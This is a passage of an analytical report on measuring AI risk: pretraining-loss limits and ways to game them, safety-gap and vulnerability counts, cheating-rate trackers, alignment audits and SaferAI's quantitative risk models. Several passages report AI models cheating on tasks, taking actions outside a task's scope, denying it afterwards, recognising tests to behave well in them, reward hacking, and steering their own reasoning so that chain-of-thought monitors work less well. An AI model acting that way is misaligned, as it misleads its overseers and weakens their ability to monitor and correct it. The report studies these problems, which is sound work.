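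| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only the August model is out of place. Seven models from one company in half a year are not much evidence, and almost any two measures that improve over time will correlate. Still, loss seems to rank models well when a company trains them in similar ways, and badly when the training method changes, as it did with reasoning models.

### What a limit on loss would slow down

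Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would get around a limit on pretraining loss. Ivanov used open-weight reasoning models, whose loss anyone can calculate. Among those with base models of equal perplexity, the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35 to 75%). The results were similar whether Ivanov calculated perplexity on code, web pages or miscellaneous training text.

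If that held for the leading companies, two years under a fixed limit would bring about as much progress as one year without it. Given the interval, the figure could be anywhere from about 8 to 18 months' worth. Ivanov says the result may not carry over to closed models and that a limit could at most halve the rate of progress. The true slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would move the money and staff they saved on pretraining to the uncapped stages.

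Halving the speed of AI progress would still be a large effect, larger than most policies under discussion could achieve. But it would be hard to detect from the loss, because the loss would stay at the limit and the progress would show up only in other measures.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that companies would also keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. If two companies both had a loss of 0.70, one with a year of unused discoveries could advance much faster after the limit was lifted than one with none. This knowledge builds up like a stock, but the loss of the best model does not reflect it.

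### The acceleration of 2026

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, METR fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times.

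The capability index has not sped up nearly as much. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose about 39 points, from 137 to 176.4, while the loss fell from 0.876 to 0.761. The loss fell more than fifty times as much in the second period, but the index rose less than twice as much. Someone who saw only the loss chart would conclude that OpenAI made almost no progress until 2026 and then improved rapidly.

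Some of the bend in OpenAI's graph may come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI used so little unseen text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for that. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it usually splits a text into fewer tokens. Each token then carries more of the text's information, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI made no correction, the early progress was probably somewhat better than it looks.

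Anthropic's loss curve has a similar shape. Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, stayed there for three models, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.225 by November. Two companies with separate test sets are unlikely to have made the same mistake in the same year, so pretraining progress probably did speed up.

The date of the bend greatly affects how long the industry would have to prepare for an agreed limit. OpenAI's unreleased model is at 0.732. At the new rate, loss would reach 0.70, the top of Pachocki's range, in two and a half months and the bottom of the range in four months. At the old rate, it would take about 17 and 28 months.

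### What a step in loss is worth

Nobody knows how low the loss can go. No model could predict which name a programmer will pick for a new file, so even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test were 0.60, the step from 0.761 to 0.732 would have covered 18% of the remaining distance. If it were 0.30, the same step would have covered 6%. Both minimums are hypothetical, but nobody can rule either out, so nobody knows how much of the distance the step covered.

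The link between pretraining loss and abilities is even looser. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's warning about 0.68 to 0.70 is based on extrapolating recent progress, and nobody can say which abilities the next 0.05 change in loss will bring.

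O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, makes the same complaint from an engineering perspective. Loss measures how well a model compresses text but has little bearing on what an agent would do with access to other computer systems. O'Shei would rather companies test that behavior directly in isolated environments.

Pachocki offers one mechanism linking loss to danger, and it is more specific than anything offered for compute or benchmark scores. Developers read the reasoning that models write out, their "chain of thought", to catch bad behaviour. Pachocki's earlier essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that reasoning increasingly mixes with messages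 and tool use that developers have to supervise. Through the first of these causes, a lower loss makes a model harder to monitor, which raises the risk that misalignment goes unnoticed. The mechanism is sensible, but nobody has quantified it.

### Comparing one company with another

GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, but each company uses its own private text and its own units, so the difference doesn't mean that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

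Part of the difference comes from how finely each company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one company splits a text into 1,000 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. Another company's model predicts the whole text exactly as well but splits it into 1,300 tokens, so its loss per token is 900 / 1,300, or 0.69. The second model would be inside Pachocki's danger range and the first would be far outside it, although they predict the text equally well.

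Differences in tokenization are easy to correct for, as OpenAI's employees said when Davidmanheim raised the problem. If two models have the same total loss on a text, dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens gives them the same figure. Differences in the test text are harder to correct for. Code is more predictable than poetry, and a company's models will do better on text that resembles their training data. A published test would not stay valid, because copies of it would get into training data and models would memorise it.

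Much as NOAA keeps cylinders of air as a standard, an outside body could keep a secret collection of text and measure every company's base model on it. This is feasible in principle, since the calculation is simple and two people who run the same model on the same text should get practically the same answer. Companies would have to let the outside body run their raw models, which they now guard closely. Until such a body exists, outsiders can check the loss of open-weight models but have to trust the developers' figures for the rest.

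Mowshowitz, on Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks it is fine if the numbers can't be compared across companies at first, because how each company's own models change over time matters more. That seems right for tracking a trend, but a common limit needs 0.70 to mean the same thing at every company.

### Making the loss look worse

Companies usually want their models to score well, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make models score badly. Kaplan's second objection is that they could do this with almost no downside. 机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples, some of which an honest engineer might do anyway.

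Developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of the change that each training step makes to the model, towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could reduce it differently, finish with a higher loss, and still have an equally good model after reinforcement learning. It could also train the model partly on another objective, switch to a method such as text diffusion, which does not predict one token after another, or let the format of the test text drift away from the format its models are used to.

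Neither customers nor a company's own staff use pretraining loss, so nobody would complain if the figure got worse. Lowering a capability index would be much harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and Kaplan thinks auditors would be more likely to catch that lie.

Stein-Perlman agrees that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim disagrees in part, and thinks a base model's loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, except by deliberate sabotage. They may both be right, because a company that set out to cheat could do so easily but would leave traces in its training records. An inspector with access to those records could ask why the learning rate changed in the month the limit took effect, so the measure needs inspectors inside the company.

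### Bigger base models or more reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that the limit could make AI more dangerous. If companies can't improve their base models, they will apply far more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper ones. They might also move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't count it.

Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. A mistake in one task's rewards can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the work, and more training strengthens the habit. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. Strong base models, however, seem to generalise better from alignment training, and Anthropic's audits found less misaligned behaviour in its larger recent models, though Kaplan calls that evidence preliminary.

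Pachocki's worry about chains of thought supports the opposite conclusion, and Kaplan accepts the facts behind it. OpenAI has found that as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without written reasoning, and that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is somewhat harder to read than that of earlier models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than its predecessors at controlling its chain of thought on request. Kaplan answers that the models companies use as monitors can improve along with the models they monitor.

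The two chief scientists disagree about which is worse, a smarter base model that needs less visible reasoning or a weaker one that has been through much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan has one comparison of four models and considerable experience with faulty rewards. Pachocki has measurements of declining monitorability, but has not shown that limiting pretraining would reverse the decline once companies had shifted to more reinforcement learning. A low pretraining loss might therefore be good news on one view and bad news on the other. Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle the question, which would spend the same compute on pretraining in one model and reinforcement learning in another, then run the same audits on both.

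### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements. Companies would track a capability index measured after all training is complete, results on internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how involved people still are. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to accept such evaluators. Companies would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

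This is closer to Pachocki's position than the headlines suggested, since Pachocki had asked for perplexity "and other measurements" from the start. Both sides now want several measurements, and disagree mostly about whether loss should be the one used to stop a company from training.

A panel of measures avoids some of the problems of a single number. If a company must pause when any measure crosses its own threshold, nobody has to convert loss into index points or decide how much monitoring offsets a given speed of research. GPT-4.5 would have crossed the threshold for loss, and o3 the threshold for score. But a panel produces more false alarms, and companies can still game each measure separately.

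The panel also doesn't address when a company may continue, which is the other half of Pachocki's rule. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is, and would prefer caps on compute or delays before companies use new models. If Stein-Perlman is right, companies that reached the first limit would have to stop indefinitely or continue on weak evidence, even if they had measured the loss accurately.

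## Testing counts of unresolved safety problems

A company can measure its models carefully and still leave known faults in them, so another way to track risk is to count the faults. A safety gap is a known or suspected failure of a model or its safeguards that nobody has fixed. Examples include a phrasing that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, or a monitor that fails to detect an AI agent deleting its own logs. The number of gaps looks much more like a stock than a capability score does, because people find new gaps each month, fix some and leave the rest.

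### The backlog equation

The balance equation for unresolved problems is

unresolved next month = unresolved this month + newly found − fixed

All the terms are in the same unit, and most problems last from one month to the next, so on paper the count passes the accumulation test. But a tonne of CO2 enters the air whether or not anyone notices it, while a problem enters this count only when somebody finds it. The problems that exist follow a different equation:

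existing next month = existing this month + newly created − fixed

Finding a problem adds one to the first total and nothing to the second. Here is an invented program that starts with 100 flaws, none of them known:

| Year | Created | Found | Fixed | Known and unfixed | Existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 95 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 35 | 75 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 85 |

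In year 2 the company searches three times as hard for flaws. Its backlog grows sevenfold, although the program has 20 fewer flaws than before. In year 3 it writes a lot of new code and hardly tests it, so the backlog shrinks while the program gets worse. Anyone who saw only the backlog would wrongly conclude that the program got worse in year 2 and better in year 3.

### More than 100,000 software flaws

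Software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers use to break into computers, are the best-measured case. Authorised organisations give each published vulnerability an identifier called a CVE. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that a count by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, passed 100,000 for the year by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a rival count of 97,664 on November 14, against 48,150 in 2025. The two counts are within a few percent of each other, so this number does well on outside measurement.

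Software did not become twice as dangerous in a year, though. VulnCheck thinks researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one academic test, language models found under 20% of vulnerabilities in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026. At those rates, the number of flaws found in an unchanged program with 1,000 of them would have risen from under 200 to over 850. In a real search, OpenAI's agents found 948 flaws that were already in the core of the Linux operating system (Claessens, 2026, *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux*).

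Some of the rise comes from changes in how vulnerabilities are found and recorded. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, notes in *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) that the organisations that issue identifiers have been clearing backlogs, and that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny. The number of organisations that can issue identifiers has also grown, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities.

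A few of the flaws don't exist. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Aucun risque pour la sécurité*, describes a flaw in the database program SQLite that an AI had made up. It received the maximum severity score of 10, and American and Dutch cybersecurity agencies repeated the warning. SQLite's creator had to press hard before anyone withdrew it.

The number of flaws that attackers use is a better clue to danger. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number of new records, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The ratio was still about 1.4% in mid-November, when VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for the year. Attackers used flaws that researchers had found with AI tools at about the same rate, 14 out of 1,061.

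It is tempting to find a steady 1.4% reassuring. But if the total doubles and the share stays the same, attackers are using twice as many flaws. If the share fell from 1.9% to 1.4% over a year in which the total doubled, they are using about 50% more:

2 × 1.4 / 1.9 = 1.47

Other organisations also find that exploited flaws are increasing much more slowly than recorded ones. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*).

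The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is also an unreliable measure. Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because changes in who may issue identifiers affect only the number published. The exploited count also lags, because officials list a flaw only after they have evidence of an attack. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and Talos knew of attacks on only one of them at the time. The list also doesn't show how many victims each flaw had. Attackers reuse flaws that work, so one entry could represent a single break-in or thousands.

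Publishing a flaw can even increase the danger for a while. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a fix, work out what the fix repaired, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. According to VulnCheck, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Defenders therefore have less time to respond, which a count of flaws wouldn't show.

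Talos expects the surge to end. AI models have been finding known types of flaw in old code rather than new types, and old code will run out. For example, researchers identified the format string flaw in 2000, and discoveries of it climbed until 2005 and then declined. If Talos is right, the yearly count will eventually fall sharply, which will be good news only if it happens because programmers have fixed the old flaws.

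### What leaves Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in widely used software with its Claude models, and it publishes a ledger of the results. This is unusually open, and the ledger comes close to being a working backlog equation. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down its 7,349 entries as of November 2:

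| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The breakdown comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, whose article, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also gives the figures for September 8. On that date 2,287 entries were open, counting those that Anthropic had yet to report. Over the next eight weeks the ledger changed like this:

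2,287 + 4,613 new − 15 fixed − 174 withdrawn − 1,652 duplicates = 5,059

About 1,840 entries left the backlog, 15 because of repairs and the rest through corrections to the list. If Anthropic had not checked for duplicates, the backlog would have been a third larger, but the software would have been just as safe. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of its published totals fell between October and November for this reason, whereas tidying records does not lower CO2 readings.

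The numbers of open and fixed flaws also depend on who counts them. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws, nearly three times VulnCheck's 217. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the larger figure includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the smaller one covers only entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's figures of 5,087 reported and 629 patched flaws leave about 4,460 open. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck has products to sell, which may explain its harsh tone. Anthropic and VulnCheck agree that maintainers have fixed only a small part of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

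An open report isn't always a real flaw either. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described real but low-severity ones. Severity ratings are also disputed. In one comparison that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers put the share at 51.3%. A backlog weighted by severity would therefore depend heavily on who did the rating.

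Anthropic's backlog also depends on its staffing. Claude has produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 of them. They judged 94.2% of those to be real, but they probably did not review a random sample, so that rate may not hold for the rest. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. If it hired twice as many reviewers, the number of known, unfixed flaws would probably jump, even though the software would, if anything, become safer.

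A legal limit on the number of unresolved safety problems would reward companies for not looking for them. This makes the count easier to game than any other candidate measure, because a company can keep it low by not testing, which requires no technical trick and saves money. A company could also combine ten related problems into one report, or argue that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) is the same problem in English and in Zulu. A rule based on how quickly companies fix known problems would be harder to game, but it would still discourage them from looking for more.

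### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

One remedy is to hold the search constant, for example by running the same tool for the same number of hours each quarter. Changes in the count would then reflect the software more and the searchers less. This works until developers start running the tool on their own code before release, after which the count will fall towards zero for the one kind of flaw that the tool can detect.

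Another remedy comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. Two teams that search the same software can use the same method, known as capture-recapture. Suppose Team A finds 40 flaws and Team B finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. Team B found 12 of Team A's 40, or 30%. If Team B was just as good at finding all the other flaws, its 30 findings are 30% of the total:

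40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain that neither has found. A company could add those 42 to its backlog to estimate how many flaws exist, which is the quantity that matters.

The estimate depends on the two searches being independent and on every flaw being about equally easy to find. If the software had another 200 flaws that neither team's tools could detect, the teams would still find 40 and 30 flaws, with 12 in common. The formula would still give 100, and the teams could not tell from their results that the true number was 300.

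The error can also be less extreme. Suppose there are 50 easy flaws, of which each team finds 60%, and 100 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each team then finds 40 flaws, 30 easy and 10 hard. On average, 18 easy flaws and one hard one will be on both lists, so the estimate is 40 × 40 / 19, or about 84, when the true total is 150. If the teams divide the code between them, they will have few flaws in common and the formula will greatly overestimate the total. Otherwise the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

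Separate teams sometimes find the same flaw. VulnCheck noticed that AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger don't measure this kind of overlap, though. Garrity takes them as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of its own findings. Overlap between two teams that both search with Claude could also be misleading, since they would probably miss the same flaws.

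The method is weakest for misalignment because a misaligned model, unlike a flaw in a program, could try to avoid detection. If it recognises tests, it could behave well for both teams. The most serious failures may then be the ones neither team can see, and comparing the two lists would not reveal them.

### Cheating rates and audit scores

Testers can avoid part of the search problem by measuring how often a model misbehaves in a fixed set of situations, since running more trials doesn't by itself raise the rate. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of such rates, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its task in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rates of the two Google models differ almost eightfold, so a model's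 developer is a poor guide to how often it cheats.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how often AI models cheated in its tests of hacking ability, counting any banned shortcut or action outside the task's scope as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs per model. Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the three OpenAI models are too close to rank.

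The Claude model cheated least of those four, while on Gray Swan's tracker an OpenAI model cheated less than a Claude model. Both results can be right, because the models and the tasks were different. But a cheating rate applies only to the tasks used to measure it, so a company whose products do badly on one set can truthfully cite results from another. Asking the models about their cheating doesn't help much. AISI found that they did not consistently admit to it, and called it wrong less than half the time.

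AISI also concluded that how much a model cheats depends substantially on how the company trains it and "not just raw capability", according to the news site The Decoder. This is a reason to measure cheating rates, since they provide information that compute, capability scores and pretraining loss leave out.

The total amount of cheating depends on how much a model is used as well as on its cheating rate. A model that cheats on 0.8% of ten million daily tasks cheats 80,000 times a day, while one that cheats on 62.8% of ten thousand daily tasks cheats about 6,300 times. These usage figures are invented, but popular models do run far more tasks than obscure ones. The rate also ignores severity. Most of this cheating would be trivial, such as an agent looking up an answer it should have worked out, but the rate gives it the same weight as an agent attacking the computer running the test.

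Anthropic's automated alignment audits give a score instead of a rate, and lower is better. 机器之心 reports the results that Kaplan published for four models that went through their later training at about the same time:

| Model | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan would expect this order if larger base models learn more from alignment training. Fable's score is 16% below Haiku's, but nobody has shown that equal steps on this scale are equal amounts of misbehaviour, so the gap doesn't show that Fable is 16% safer. Kaplan also warns that Fable 5.2 had the highest score for recognising that it was in a test. The audit score therefore can't distinguish between Fable being the best-behaved of the four and Fable being the best at recognising tests and behaving well in them.

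### Incident databases

All of these numbers come from tests and searches. Incident databases instead record harm that has already happened. Volunteers and editors run the best known, the AI Incident Database, which has gathered reports since 2020, mostly from the press. They group articles about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that automatically picks out AI incidents from news articles.

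An incident count has a great advantage over a count of safety gaps because it records real harm. But it doesn't show how many problems remain unresolved, because incidents stay in the count after the company fixes the cause, so the total only goes up. The number added each year depends on how many people use AI, how interested journalists are that year, and which languages the editors can read. Incidents also vary widely in severity, since a fatal self-driving car crash and an offensive chatbot reply each count as one.

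The databases miss whatever the press misses, including most failures inside AI companies, scams whose victims never learn they were talking to a machine, and attacks in which nobody can tell how much AI helped. California's SB 53 should fill a small part of this gap by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The law's compute threshold also leaves out most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

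Incident counts are least informative about catastrophes, since there haven't been any. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 26% every year for ten years, the chance of getting through all ten without one would be 0.74^10, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, ten years without a catastrophe can therefore rule out only annual risks above 26%, and nearly everyone who worries about AI has a lower figure in mind. The assumption of a constant risk is also wrong, because the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2016. Smaller incidents and near misses are more useful, as they are in aviation, but a rise in reports of near misses there can simply mean that crews have become more willing to file them.

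### The same gaps in a stronger model

METR's October 20, 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report suggests that even a complete list of a company's safety gaps would not settle how much risk there is. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have stopped them.

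METR found many gaps. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and after seeing them METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who counted gaps from the published report would therefore have counted too few.

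So there were many gaps, but the risk was low. If Anthropic put a much more capable model behind the same monitoring, the number of gaps would stay the same and the risk would rise. This is already happening to some extent, because Anthropic's internal models kept improving through the autumn, and every gain weakens METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low. A higher count can also come with less risk, since a hundred known jailbreaks for a model with little knowledge of chemistry are less worrying than one for a model with a great deal.

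A count of unresolved problems can also fall because a report is better written, even if the model, its safeguards and the danger stay the same. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, but the risk may have been very low all along. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, which could close the gap in the argument.

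## Why misuse, misalignment and power concentration do not add up to one number

None of the AI measures tested so far has a damage function. Climate economists have several, which differ by a factor of more than ten, but nobody can convert a model's compute, capability index or pretraining loss into an expected number of deaths. A few researchers have started to work on this conversion, mostly for cyberattacks, where there is at least a record of past harm.

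### How an AI risk model works

The most developed method comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a specific threat scenario, such as a criminal gang that locks a company's computers and demands a ransom. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their example lists allow 560 combinations, most of which they would drop as implausible or rare. For each scenario they keep, they calculate

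expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate the four factors for a world in which attackers don't use AI, mostly from past incidents. Then they estimate them again for attackers who have an AI model of a given ability, and call the increase "uplift". Here is an invented example:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
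| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $60 million |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the harm triples because the increases multiply. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four estimates in the last column could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true harm could be anywhere from about $4 million to $960 million.

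An attacker has to complete several steps, so the chance of success is also a product. Suppose a gang has a 50% chance of getting into the network, then a 25% chance of producing malware that works there, then a 40% chance of collecting the money. Its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 5%. If AI helps only with the malware and raises that step to 40%, the overall chance becomes 8%. Breaking an attack into steps is useful even if the final dollar figure is poor, because it shows defenders which step is holding attackers back.

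The modelers use benchmarks to estimate uplift. Murray and colleagues would like to calculate risk directly from a model's capabilities, but they consider the links between the two too complex, so they ask experts instead. Each expert reads a description of a benchmark task, imagines an AI model for which that task is the hardest it can reliably do, and estimates how likely a gang with full access to the model would be to complete a given step. The expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts may revise their numbers after a group discussion. A computer then picks values at random from the experts' ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to show how widely the total could vary.

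### Five experts and a hard puzzle

SaferAI's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), tried this on a single step, the chance that a cybercrime group would create working malware for an attack on a large American company. The study used five of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, which records how long the fastest human team took on each one. For those five, the times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. Professional forecasters had already put the chance without AI at 25%.

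The researchers invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Five gave usable answers on every puzzle, after two dropped out, two left halfway through and two misread the question. In the researchers' summary, the AI models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

The individual answers are more informative than that range. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzle, three experts gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and the other two gave 38%. The average is 58%, but none of the five gave an answer between 38% and 70%.

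The three high estimates came from one discussion group and the two low ones from the other. Members of the first group thought that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. Members of the second thought that real malware development is messier than any puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use AI models well. Both groups had the same information about the AI but disagreed about what it meant. Discussion may also have widened the gap, since each group settled on its own reasoning. On the second-hardest puzzle, one member of the first group moved from 40% to 55% after talking to colleagues who had said 55% and 60%.

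Murray and colleagues recommended uplift studies, in which people attempt the real task with and without AI, so that experts have to guess less. They concluded that more puzzles would not help.

### Nine cyberattack scenarios

SaferAI later applied the full method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts and recruited nine, who estimated only one scenario. Because that scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing the roles of five invented security specialists, estimated the figures for AI-assisted attacks in the others.

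People and Claude both made estimates for a scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The factors are multiplied together, so halving just three of them would cut the total to an eighth of its size. The two estimates of how much AI adds to total harm differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

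According to the models, the AI of autumn 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Claude reasoned that AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But part of the apparent fall in risk came from Claude giving narrower and more even ranges than the baseline had, which left out some of the rare, very costly attacks that pull an average up.

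The human experts grew less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had seen such a model. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers so that other experts could see precisely where they disagree, which nobody can do with a phrase like "meaningful uplift".

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists and finds the same weaknesses across the field. Most risk models assume that their factors are independent, although an AI model that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for these links takes a lot of work, because five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45. Any total is also likely to be too low, because a scenario that nobody has modelled counts as zero.

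Climate damage estimates also vary widely, but they rest on data that others can check. Economists use records of economies in hotter and cooler years, and critics traced one inflated estimate to bad data from Uzbekistan because they could get the data and rerun the analysis. Nobody can do the same with an expert's belief that a puzzle-solving AI would raise a gang's chances from 25% to 70%. Jackson and colleagues point out that insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened.

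Cyberattacks are the most hopeful case, because they happen every day. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and reported losses hardly change, the model is probably wrong. Over several years, these checks could produce a respectable damage function for ordinary cybercrime. Progress will be slow because victims hide attacks and criminals don't publish their failures. The baseline for comparison is also shrinking, because soon hardly any attackers will be working without AI.

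### Misuse depends on access, intent and defences

Capability affects misuse, misalignment and power concentration in different ways, and each risk also depends on things that can change while capability stays the same. This weakens the simplest argument for a single number, which is that capability drives all three risks. Capability does affect their scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, says that "more capable AI systems create larger-scale risks," which is hard to dispute. If the best AI in the world could only play chess, there would be little to fear from any of the three.

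For misuse, one of those things is access. SaferAI's pilot asked only how likely an attacker was to succeed *given* access to the AI model. Suppose the average answer for the hardest puzzle, 58%, is right, and that safeguards keep nine gangs out of ten from using the model for malware. Those nine still have their old 25% chance, so the average across all gangs is

0.1 × 58% + 0.9 × 25% = 28%

If someone steals the model's weights and posts them online, the average rises to 58%. The benchmark score is the same before and after.

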